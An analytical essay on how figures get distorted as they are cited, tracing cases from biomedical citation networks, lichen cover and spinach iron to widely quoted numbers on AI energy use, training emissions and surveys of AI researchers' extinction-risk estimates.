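Greenberg then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical papers available at the time. Five of the six critical papers became "authorities", meaning papers with many influential incoming citations. This confirms that selective citing was enough to produce the imbalance, though the result is not very surprising, since the simulation had added those citations.

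The study covers only one claim, which Greenberg chose for its importance to patients, so it doesn't show how common such networks are. Greenberg classified the statements himself, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers. He did no experiments to test whether the claim was true.

### When it is reasonable to follow others

Greenberg suggests that the belief may have spread through an information cascade. Economists developed this idea in the early 1990s to explain how sensible people can follow one another into error. In a simple example, writers decide one after another whether a claim is true. Each has private evidence that supports the correct verdict 70% of the time, and can see the earlier writers' verdicts but not their evidence.

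The first writer to judge a claim relies on their own evidence. So does the second, because the first verdict alone is not enough to outweigh it. If the first two agree, a third writer whose evidence points the other way is outnumbered two to one and should defer to them. The fourth writer knows that the third would have agreed with the first two either way, so the third verdict adds no information and the fourth writer should defer as well. The same is true of everyone who follows, so a hundred verdicts may reflect the evidence of only two people.

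With these numbers, the first two writers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the process starts again. The cascade is wrong in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%. A writer who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so each writer is reasonable to defer. But the group does worse than it could, since if a hundred writers had all revealed their own evidence, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

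Careless copying can produce the same long list of identical claims as a cascade, but for a different reason. A careless copier has no contrary evidence to set aside, having skipped a check that might have supplied some. Reading the source can fix this. In a cascade, every writer may have read the source carefully, but each lacks the private evidence that the others kept to themselves. In theory, new public evidence can easily break a cascade, but Greenberg doubts this holds in biomedicine, where contradicted claims often persist.

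His own case may not have been a cascade in this sense, because people who don't know of any contrary evidence aren't overruling it. He points out that no review article mentioned the critical data, so many authors may have been unaware of them. He also says that researchers who repeat the accepted view may find it easier to publish and get grants, which gives them a reason to repeat the claim but is not evidence for it.

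The misuse of Porter and Jick's letter looks like careless copying, since anyone who read its five sentences would have learned that the patients were in hospital. But a busy doctor in 1998 who had seen a dozen colleagues cite the letter had some reason to assume they had read it.

### Circular sourcing

Agreement between writers is good evidence only if they reached their views separately. A claim can seem well supported because people keep citing it, even though nobody has added any evidence. Social scientists call this the "Woozle effect", after a story in A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh*. Pooh and Piglet follow the tracks of what they think is a Woozle around a group of trees, and become alarmed as more footprints join the trail, not realizing that the footprints are their own.

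In circular sourcing, a text cites a page that took the claim from that same text. Wikipedia is prone to this because its editors look for published sources and journalists look things up on Wikipedia. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had invented the name as a joke. The name then appeared in British newspapers, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them, the *Telegraph*, as evidence for it, as Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014.

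Two scientists created a similar loop by accident, and one of them later helped to uncover it. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) investigates the claim that lichens cover 8% of the world's land. Douglas Larson first heard the number as a graduate student in 1974, in a seminar by Vernon Ahmadjian, a leading lichen researcher. Larson repeated it at a conference in 1986 and in the 1987 proceedings, without mentioning Ahmadjian. In 1995 Ahmadjian used the figure in a letter to the journal *BioScience* and credited it to Larson, apparently without realising that it came from his own seminar. Readers could now cite either scientist, though neither had any data. The account of the seminar depends on Larson's memory, but the proceedings and the letter are both in print, and neither contains any evidence for the number.

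Drotos and colleagues found the figure in 76 academic articles, 13 books and other academic documents, and 37 items in popular media. Only three of the popular items gave a source. Seventeen of the articles changed the number, to anything from 6% to 10%. At least 12 stated it as a certainty instead of an estimate.

At least 18 articles, or about 24%, changed what the number measured. Larson and Ahmadjian had both written about land where lichens are the dominant form of life, but in these articles the number became a figure for lichen cover, abundance or even diversity. Most of the articles surveyed cited one of the two originals directly, so the 0.8 chance of survival in the made-up example above is plausible, at least for this claim. Nobody has surveyed the world's lichens, so the true figure might be 8% or something quite different.

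The people who repeated the claim had some reason to trust it, since they could not measure the world's lichens themselves and Ahmadjian was an expert. But if they had looked at either publication, they would have seen that it gave no evidence.

### Debunkings with errors of their own

Writers who correct a false statistic can be just as careless about sources. Lusk's *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* reproduces a sentence from a 1995 medical article in which K. Sune Larsson wrote that people had believed spinach to be rich in iron since the 1930s because of a misplaced decimal point, which had supposedly made the iron content look ten times too high. Larsson's source was a 1981 article by Terence Hamblin in the *British Medical Journal*.

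Ole Bjørn Rekdal followed up the reference in *Academic urban legends* (2014), which skybrian quotes at length in a forum post, *Academic urban legends about spinach and iron*. Hamblin had dated the decimal error to the 1890s and its discovery to the 1930s, so Larsson had confused the dates. More importantly, Hamblin gave no reference for the story and named no one who had made or discovered the error. Rekdal found no sign that the error had ever happened. The correction was right that spinach is a poor source of iron, since it has no more than other green vegetables and contains substances that hinder absorption, but there was no evidence for its explanation of the myth.

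Rekdal thinks the decimal-point story started with the nutritionist Arnold Bender. In a 1972 lecture, Bender said that the fame of spinach "may well have grown from a misplaced decimal point", and in a 1977 letter to *The Spectator* he wrote that it "appears to have been based on" one. Hamblin stated the story as fact in 1981, and by 1982 Bender did too. Hamblin named no source, so the link to Bender is an inference, though a reasonable one.

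Many authors then repeated the story, often without a reference. Rekdal notes that when academics copy one another this way, one mistaken interpretation looks like several independent statements that confirm each other. In a 2014 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, a writer described having believed the decimal story and being "shaken" by Rekdal's article.

*The wrong old narrative*, a blog post, reports that a 1939 paper on iron did contain a decimal error, but in the figure for butter beans. A journal printed the correction in 1940, directly after a summary of research on oxalic acid in spinach and other vegetables. The blogger suggests that Bender, or the colleague who told him the story, merged the two in memory. This explanation is ingenious, but nobody can check it. Even if it is right, the original story is still unsupported, since the blogger found no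 misplaced decimal point in the old figures for spinach either.

The correction of the opioid story was itself misreported within days. BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* reported that about 80% of citations had used the letter to justify opioids, but that was the share that didn't mention the hospital, and 72.2% had cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare. The article also dated the 183,000 deaths from prescription opioids to 1990–2015, whereas Leung and colleagues had counted from 1999. A summary of a *Los Angeles Times* story in California Healthline's *How One Letter To The Editor Helped Shape The Course* gave the number of patients who took a narcotic as 11,822 instead of 11,882. A writer for Inverse summarised the letter as a claim about patients with chronic pain, which was the misreading that Leung and colleagues had set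 out to correct.

Sound debunkings may not have much effect either. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 (76%) affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral, and only 40 (7%) rejected it. Letrud and Hernes suggest that criticism may even help a myth to spread. Their counts do not establish this, because the writers who affirmed the myth might have repeated it even if nobody had criticised it. But a writer who knew about the criticism would normally have tried to answer it, so many of them had probably not read the debunking they cited.

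## Figures about AI's energy use and business results that lost their conditions

Most of the texts behind well-known figures about AI are online, so a reader can trace a number back and see what changed at each step. The older claim that lichens cover 8% of the world's land, by contrast, goes back to a seminar that nobody recorded.

### Ten times a Google search

One common claim is that a request to ChatGPT uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. The figure for a Google search dates from January 2009, when Google published it in response to a misattributed statistic. The *Sunday Times* had reported that two Google searches produced about as much carbon dioxide as boiling a kettle, and credited a study by the Harvard physicist Alex Wissner-Gross. In TechNewsWorld's *Harvard Physicist Sets Record Straight on Internet Carbon Study*, Wissner-Gross said that the study never mentioned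 Google. He said of the kettle comparison, "I have no idea where they got those statistics." Google's blog post replying to the newspaper (2009) put an average search at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours (Wh). Full Fact's *How energy intensive is a Google search?* (2019) warned that this estimate was old and that searches might have become more efficient.

The "ten times" figure comes from John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In February 2023 he told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The full story, which Inquirer Business (2023) reprinted under a headline about a "billion-dollar search problem", is about money. It puts a Google search at about a fifth of a cent and a ChatGPT conversation at a couple of cents or more, at least ten times as much. Hennessy expected the cost to fall quickly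 and called it "a couple year problem at worst".

That October, Alex de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, treated the cost ratio as a ratio of electricity use. He multiplied 0.3 Wh per search by ten to get roughly 3 Wh per chatbot exchange. But most of the cost of running AI is in the chips. By De Vries's figures, the servers needed to add a chatbot to every Google search would cost about $33 billion a year in depreciation and use 29.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $2.9 billion, less than a tenth of the depreciation. A request that costs ten times as much as a search could therefore use much less than ten times the energy.

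The more precise figure of 2.9 Wh comes from a second calculation by de Vries. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers to answer 195 million requests a day. At 6.5 kilowatts each, the servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or "at most" 2.9 Wh per request. The calculation assumes that every server runs at full power around the clock, but it leaves out cooling, so 2.9 Wh is not a strict maximum.

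The number of servers depended on how long the requests were. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, an analysis from early 2025, points out that SemiAnalysis assumed 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 2,000 of output. In one large collection of chatbot conversations, the average answer was under 300 tokens.

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, trace the 3 Wh figure to Hennessy alone. They object that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI and that the search figure was 16 years old. They do not mention the SemiAnalysis calculation or that Hennessy was talking about money.

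### From a commentary to the news

In early 2024 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, used the same pair of numbers in its annual electricity report. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces the passage, which omits the words "at most" and gives ChatGPT's consumption as 2.9 Wh per request. The agency calculated that answering all 9 billion daily Google searches at that rate would take almost 10 TWh of additional electricity a year. But 9 billion × 2.9 Wh × 365 is 9.5 TWh in total, and ordinary searches would already account for about 1 TWh of that, so the increase would be about 8.5 TWh.

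The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American nonprofit, published the white paper *Powering Intelligence* in May 2024. Its summary applies the 2.9 Wh figure for ChatGPT to "AI queries" in general. The main text cites De Vries's commentary for both this figure and the one for search, so a reader can no longer see that the search figure is from 2009.

Journalists then credited the institutions with the comparison. Axios' *AI data center demand poised to juice U.S. power needs* (2024) presented it as a "stunning stat" that "EPRI finds". The Star's *Power grab* (2024) named Goldman Sachs and EPRI as its sources, and AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) named the IEA. Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, named EPRI and repeated the "additional" 10 TWh. A reader of all four articles might think that three organisations had reached the same result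 independently, but EPRI took its numbers from De Vries, and the IEA's were identical.

The estimate was for ChatGPT in early 2023, under the assumption that requests were very long. Even the more careful attribution "according to EPRI" would have left out both conditions.

Writers could have kept these conditions. Scientific American's *What Do Google's AI Answers Cost the Environment?* also used Hennessy's remark, but introduced it as a remark about financial cost and added that Hennessy expected the cost to fall.

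Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" to see how far the claim had spread, and classified 100 articles published up to 11 April 2025. The 3 Wh figure or the "ten times" comparison appeared in 53% of them. Another 22% gave a different precise figure per request, 11% gave only totals for data centres, and 8% were about other topics. Only 5% called for caution or more transparency.

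The 100 articles are not a random sample of writing about AI and energy. The search phrase favours articles that contain a figure, and the paper does not explain how Google News ranked the results or whether the 100 included reprints of the same story. One member of the team did the media analysis, and the paper does not mention a second rater. The paper states that 75% of the articles relayed estimates without mentioning uncertainty "or even citing the sources", yet its example of an article with the 3 Wh claim, by Trindade Pereira, names EPRI. The count is good evidence that people who looked up the subject in spring 2025 would usually have come across the claim, but the percentages are rough.

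### The figures that replaced 3 Wh

Epoch AI estimated that a typical request to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model in early 2025, used about 0.3 Wh. It assumed an answer of 500 tokens and a model with 100 billion active parameters (adjustable numbers in the model). Each token takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so the answer takes 10^14 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do almost 10^15 per second but probably runs at about a tenth of that in practice, so the answer occupies one chip for about a second. Including its share of the data centre's other equipment, the chip draws about 1,050 watts, which over one second is 0.29 Wh.

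Epoch AI had to guess that the model had 100 billion parameters because OpenAI had not published its size. The resulting energy estimate applies only to short questions. It rises to 2.5 Wh if the user attaches a document of 10,000 tokens, and to almost 40 Wh if the document has 100,000 tokens.

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. According to the Energy Institute, no more detail emerged. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton lists what a reader would need to know to use the number, including which model it describes, what period it covers, and whether it includes cooling and training.

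Google gave more detail that August, when it reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, called this the most transparent estimate yet from a big AI company. But multiplying the median by the number of prompts doesn't give total consumption, because a few very long requests could use most of the electricity without changing the median.

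Ritchie (2025) reports in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* that Google also estimated its median prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier. That would have been about 8 Wh. So 3 Wh may have been too high for ChatGPT in 2024 but too low for Gemini.

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft modelled large-scale systems under realistic working conditions in their 2026 paper, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. Their median was 0.31 Wh per query, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh, and they conclude that prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. Like Epoch AI's number, the median comes from a model of the servers rather than measurements, but it is close to the figures Google and Altman gave. Long reasoning tasks and work by AI agents used more than ten times as much energy per query.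 If these made up 10% of requests, total consumption could more than double.

Other estimates for agents are higher still. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimates that an agent uses about 150 Wh to work on one prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, or about 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt. Willison (2026) describes an estimate by Simon Couch, a heavy user of the coding agent Claude Code, that his daily use took as much energy as about 4,400 typical queries, or one run of a dishwasher. As people give more work to agents, the 0.3 Wh figure could come to understate AI's energy use as badly as the 3 Wh figure overstated it.

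The IEA has changed its own figures. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, 2026) calculates that replacing all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. It adds that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

The figure for a Google search has received less attention. PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes 10 times less energy* reported Epoch AI's correction and concluded that ChatGPT uses about as much energy as a Google search, but this compares a 2025 estimate for ChatGPT with a 2009 figure for Google. *Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search* (2024) adjusted the old search figure for newer hardware and found that 2.9 Wh was 68 times the energy of a search, not ten times. A search would then use about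 0.04 Wh, and a chatbot request of 0.3 Wh would use about seven times as much. The original ratio may therefore have been more accurate than either of the numbers behind it. However, Google now uses language models in search too, so nobody outside the company can say how much energy a search uses today.

### As much as five cars

The second well-known energy claim is that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. It comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and two colleagues, who estimated the emissions from training several language-processing models. Their highest estimate, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), was about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including its fuel. That estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many model designs to find a good one. Developers rarely run such a search, and they reuse the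 result. The smallest training run in the paper emitted about 12 kilograms, roughly 24,000 times less.

Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, describe how the figure spread beyond the original paper's specialist readers, who would have understood what the estimate covered. One of the paper's authors promoted it with a tweet that showed the five-car comparison in a table. The tweet spread widely, and *Forbes* and *MIT Technology Review* covered the story, the latter with a headline about "a single AI model". In the 2025 sample of news articles, 9% still repeated the claim.

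The estimate was also too high for the search itself. Strubell's team had worked from a Google publication and assumed typical hardware and average American electricity. *Carbon emissions and large neural network training*, a 2021 paper by David Patterson and colleagues at Google, put the actual emissions at about 3 tonnes.

For the largest language models, however, 284 tonnes is too low. These are some of the training emissions that Luccioni and colleagues list:

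| Model | Developer | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Multiple of the 2019 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Meta | 14 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 30 | 0.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Ai2 | 101 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 552 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 1,354 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 1,900 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 8,930 | 31 |

The slogan thus overstates the first model's emissions by a factor of 20 and understates the last model's by a factor of 31. Luccioni and colleagues say that Meta's Llama 3 emitted over 40 times the five-car estimate, but they base this on 11,390 tonnes for a whole family of models. They also write that the emissions reported for recent language models "typically exceed" the estimate. Only four of the eleven models in their full list exceed it, though they chose the list to show the range and included some small models.

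### A year of ChatGPT and a flight to Paris

A LinkedIn post in February 2025 stated that using GPT-4 ten times a day for a year emits as much carbon dioxide as a flight from New York to Paris. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* traced the claim to an article in the French outlet *Vert*, which had used the online calculator EcoLogits. The fact-checkers repeated the calculation and got the same result, about 992 kilograms a year.

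The result depended on a setting that the claim does not mention, the "small conversation" that *Vert* chose from the calculator's menu. For writing a tweet, the total falls to 124 kilograms. Estimates for the flight also ranged from 322 to 1,000 kilograms across five flight calculators. The lowest estimate included only the fuel burned, whereas EcoLogits included the manufacture of the computers.

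The LinkedIn post did say that its calculation was imperfect because OpenAI had not released the data. But the warning was separate from the comparison, so people could easily repeat the comparison without it.

The calculator itself may have been a bigger problem. It gave 55 Wh for a tweet written with GPT-4, about 19 times the 2.9 Wh that critics now consider too high. The computer scientist Anne-Laure Ligozat told Science Feedback that the method was sound and the order of magnitude agreed with scientific publications, but that the uncertainty was high. The later estimates are for GPT-4o, a newer model, so they do not directly refute the 55 Wh. Without data from OpenAI, even an expert had little basis for rejecting it.

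### Cutting emissions by 10%

Figures in AI's favour have spread in the same way, including the claim that AI can cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 10%. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to a 2021 report in which the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) wrote that AI "could mitigate 5 to 10%" of emissions by 2030 if companies scaled up applications that already worked. BCG based this on its experience with clients, extending results from individual business projects to the whole world, and did not publish a calculation.

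BCG repeated the range in a 2023 report that Google commissioned. The report described more kinds of projects but still did not show how their savings added up to a share of global emissions. A headline later that year attributed the number to Google. Researchers and journalists also used the number as evidence of what AI could do for the climate. People who say "10%" leave out the lower end of the range, and often the deadline and the need to scale up.

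Restoring those conditions would make the quotation accurate but not the estimate reliable. To calculate avoided emissions, someone has to specify what would have happened without AI and allow for rebound effects, where people use more of something because it has become cheaper. For example, a factory that uses AI to cut its energy use by 8% may spend the savings on producing more goods.

The IEA gives a smaller figure and states more of its conditions. It estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies and governments overcome the barriers to adopting them. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, which is for emissions rather than energy. In the same report, the IEA estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel out the saving.

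Luccioni and colleagues mistakenly write that BCG published the 2023 report ahead of COP26. That climate conference took place in 2021, and the 2023 conference was COP28.

### Does secrecy explain these errors?

Luccioni and colleagues argue that when developers do not publish reliable figures, journalists and policymakers adopt whatever substitute is available. They found that even in 2022, the best year for disclosure, only 10% of the notable AI models released came with direct information about energy use or emissions. They also looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the text that passed through it was handled by models with no such disclosure and too little data for outsiders to make an estimate. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but ChatGPT's users had no better information at the time. More than a year later,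 *The environmental impacts of AI* (2026), a policy primer, still found that transparency was not a priority for many AI companies.

The ChatGPT comparison fits this explanation fairly well. OpenAI published no figure for two and a half years after it launched the chatbot, and Google's search figure stayed in use because nothing newer replaced it. Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the IEA began to quote company figures when they appeared. If secrecy was the main cause, the 3 Wh claim should have become rarer in the news since the summer of 2025, but nobody seems to have repeated the count to check.

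"Ten times a Google search" was easier to remember than the other figures De Vries listed, and it involved two products that readers already knew. One of the others, 3.96 Wh per request for the open model BLOOM, was earlier and had better evidence behind it, because BLOOM's developers had measured its consumption in 2022. However, BLOOM ran on a research system with few users and so was probably inefficient. Secrecy does not explain why the Google comparison spread more than the other figures. It also had no part in turning a claim about money into one about electricity, since Reuters had published Hennessy's remark with its context.

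The five-car claim fits less well, because Strubell's team had published the full range of their results and explained what the highest one covered. Developers later released figures for GPT-3, BLOOM and several versions of Llama, but writers kept repeating the claim. They had the information and left it out, as writers did with the letter about addiction in hospital patients.

For the 10% claim, the missing information was BCG's calculation. Publishing AI developers' electricity bills would not help anyone estimate how much carbon dioxide AI could save in other industries.

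People can also keep using a company's disclosed figure after it goes out of date. Google published its search figure in 2009 to correct a false claim, and 14 years later De Vries multiplied it by ten. The 2025 figures from Google and the French company Mistral already need similar care. Mytton points out in *Energy use of AI inference* that the two companies used different units, workloads and boundaries for what they counted. Google gave the electricity for a median text prompt, while Mistral gave the lifecycle emissions of a short chat. A writer comparing them has to read both reports and check whether either company has published a newer one.

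## Survey and test figures in writing on AI risk

Many of the best-known figures on AI risk are opinions about the future, so a better measurement can't correct them as it could a figure for electricity use. They mean little unless the reader knows what was asked and who answered. The most famous is the claim that half of all AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

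### The survey behind "half of AI researchers"

The claim goes back to AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. By early August, 738 had replied, some only in part, a response rate of 17%.

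In one question, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it 0%.

To learn what people meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts also asked random subsets of the respondents for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version of the question gave the cause as "future AI advances", and the other gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median of 5% among the 149 people who answered the first version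 and 10% among the 162 who answered the second.

The order of these medians is odd, because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that this may be due to chance, since different people answered each version and the typical answer was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts also mentions the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one.

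A 2023 repeat of the survey, with several times as many people, produced the same two medians. But 47% of respondents to the general version gave an answer of at least 10%, compared with 51% for the version about losing control. Most people answer in round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can double the median.

### From respondents to researchers

In 2023 Tristan Harris, who campaigns on technology's effects on society, used the survey as the main argument of a popular talk. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin quotes a statement on Harris's website that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of humans going "extinct from their inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers gave AI "at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction".

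| Version | Whose opinion | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | 162 respondents | human inability to control AI | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Harris | AI researchers | human inability to control AI | extinction |
| Tegmark | AI researchers | AI | extinction |

Both writers described the people who answered one question as AI researchers in general, and both left out disempowerment. Tegmark also left out the cause, so his sentence reads like the general version of the question, which had a median of 5%.

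Omitting the word "disempowerment" could matter a good deal. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says nobody knows how much of the probability referred to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster, and the group says that simplifying to "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

Tegmark's sentence has more support than the table suggests, because 48% of the 559 people who answered the question about long-run effects gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The claim would have been correct if Tegmark had written "about half of the researchers who replied" and kept "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction".

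The historian Yuval Noah Harari and co-authors referred to "over 700 top academics" in a *New York Times* article. That many people took the survey, but Sundin points out that only 162 of them answered the question at issue. "Top academics" is also a generous description of people selected for having a paper at one of two conferences.

### The critics' 4%

Sundin calls the claim a factoid and says that the question behind it had a response rate of 4%. Dividing 162 by 4,271 does give 3.8%, but this is not a response rate, because it counts people who were never shown the question as having failed to answer it. AI Impacts did not show the question to most of the people who took the survey.

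People who quit a survey before reaching a question count as non-respondents to that question. In 2022, 17% of the people contacted responded to the survey (738 people), and 12.5% finished it (536 people). The extinction questions came near the end, so their response rate was probably between 12.5% and 17%.

A random sample of 162 is also large enough for a rough estimate. If half of the sample gave a certain answer, the margin of error for everyone who would have replied is about 8 percentage points. When AI Impacts asked 661 people the same question in 2023, 51% answered 10% or higher.

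Sundin also gets some numbers wrong. The article states that 81 of the 162 people gave a probability of 10% or more. That figure is probably just half of 162, and the true count was almost certainly higher. The median was 10%, and the median of 162 answers is halfway between the 81st and the 82nd. If exactly 81 people had given 10% or more, the 81st answer from the bottom would have been below 10%, so the 82nd would have had to be above 10%. Nobody could then have answered 10%, the most natural round number in that range.

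The headline also goes too far in denying that half of AI researchers believe in such a risk. A survey with a low response rate can neither confirm nor refute a claim about what all researchers think.

### The larger survey of 2023

For its next survey, in October 2023, AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts reports sending the survey to 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered, or 15% of the working addresses. A third version of the extinction question added a time limit, "within the next 100 years".

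| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from losing control of AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the general version, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

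The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results of both surveys in October 2025. In the abstract, Grace and colleagues state that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Later they write that 41% to 51% estimated a chance "greater than 10%". The later figure can't be right, because if 51% had answered above 10% on the question about losing control, the median answer would have been above 10%, which it was not.

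Journalists and researchers also introduced errors. Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* stated that nearly 58% of researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". Those 58% had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and "agreed" suggests a firmer belief than that. But read literally, the figure is too low, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance also thinks it could happen. At least 64% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero.

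Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* understated one of the survey's results. The article gave a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the researchers' median estimate for losing control was 10%.

The paper *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean extinction risk from AI of 14.4% within 100 years. It leaves out disempowerment, and its sources for the paragraph include Wikipedia, so the figure is second-hand. A minority of respondents gave very high probabilities, which pulled the mean well above the median of 5%.

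A writer can quote the survey properly and briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the full wording of the general question, the number of answers (1,321), the median (5%) and the mean (16.2%). Its researchers put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard beforehand and got a mean of 50.5%. They attribute the gap partly to the kind of person who attends such an event.

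AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but no results seem to have appeared. The *FAQ*, which the group updated after the journal published the 2023 results, still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon". In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for newer surveys "with a similar result" in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Anyone who searches this way will miss the surveys that disagree and won't pass them on to readers.

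### Did worried researchers reply more often?

About 85% of the people contacted did not reply, which is the more serious objection to all these figures. If 47% of those who replied gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, but only 30% of the others would have, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 30%, or about 33%.

There is some reason to suspect a bias of this kind. For *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American interviewed Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, which removed a sceptic from the sample. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face did not reply to the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking for more work.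 She suspects that junior researchers and people keen to be heard are more likely to answer, and objects that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences.

AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that it paid respondents so that people without strong views would take part. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. About 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample.

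The best evidence on the group's side is that respondents who had thought about these impacts "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that people with a long-standing worry about AI produced the result. Among people who had given the impacts little thought, those who responded could still have been more worried than those who didn't, but it is hard to see why the difference would be large if the invitation did not mention risk.

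AI Impacts' reply about people who dropped out partway is convincing for 2023 but not for 2022. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, so the median would hardly change even if the missing 5% were the least worried of all. In 2022, only 73% finished. If the missing 27% had all been less worried than everyone who stayed, the median for the whole group would be less than a third of the way up the finishers' answers, ranked from least to most worried. Such an extreme pattern is improbable, but the famous sentence comes from the 2022 survey, and the reply about drop-out uses figures from 2023.

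Critics also object to the wording of the questions. Dietterich complains that respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. The question about long-run effects did require this assumption, but the extinction questions did not, and a slightly larger share of respondents answered at least 10% to those. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, objects that none of the questions specified how AI would cause extinction.

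Grace and colleagues describe a study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. When the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the estimates were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts answers that this effect has been found only once, and that its own respondents gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities if they had thought more about the subject. The group may be right that AI researchers handle probabilities better than the public. But until someone tests AI researchers with the same examples and format, their median estimate of 5% should be treated as partly a product of how AI Impacts asked the question.

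Critics also point to the organisers' affiliations. AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, and those with the logos of AI safety groups got about the same response as those with none. This was not a careful experiment. The survey questions are public, so readers can judge the wording themselves.

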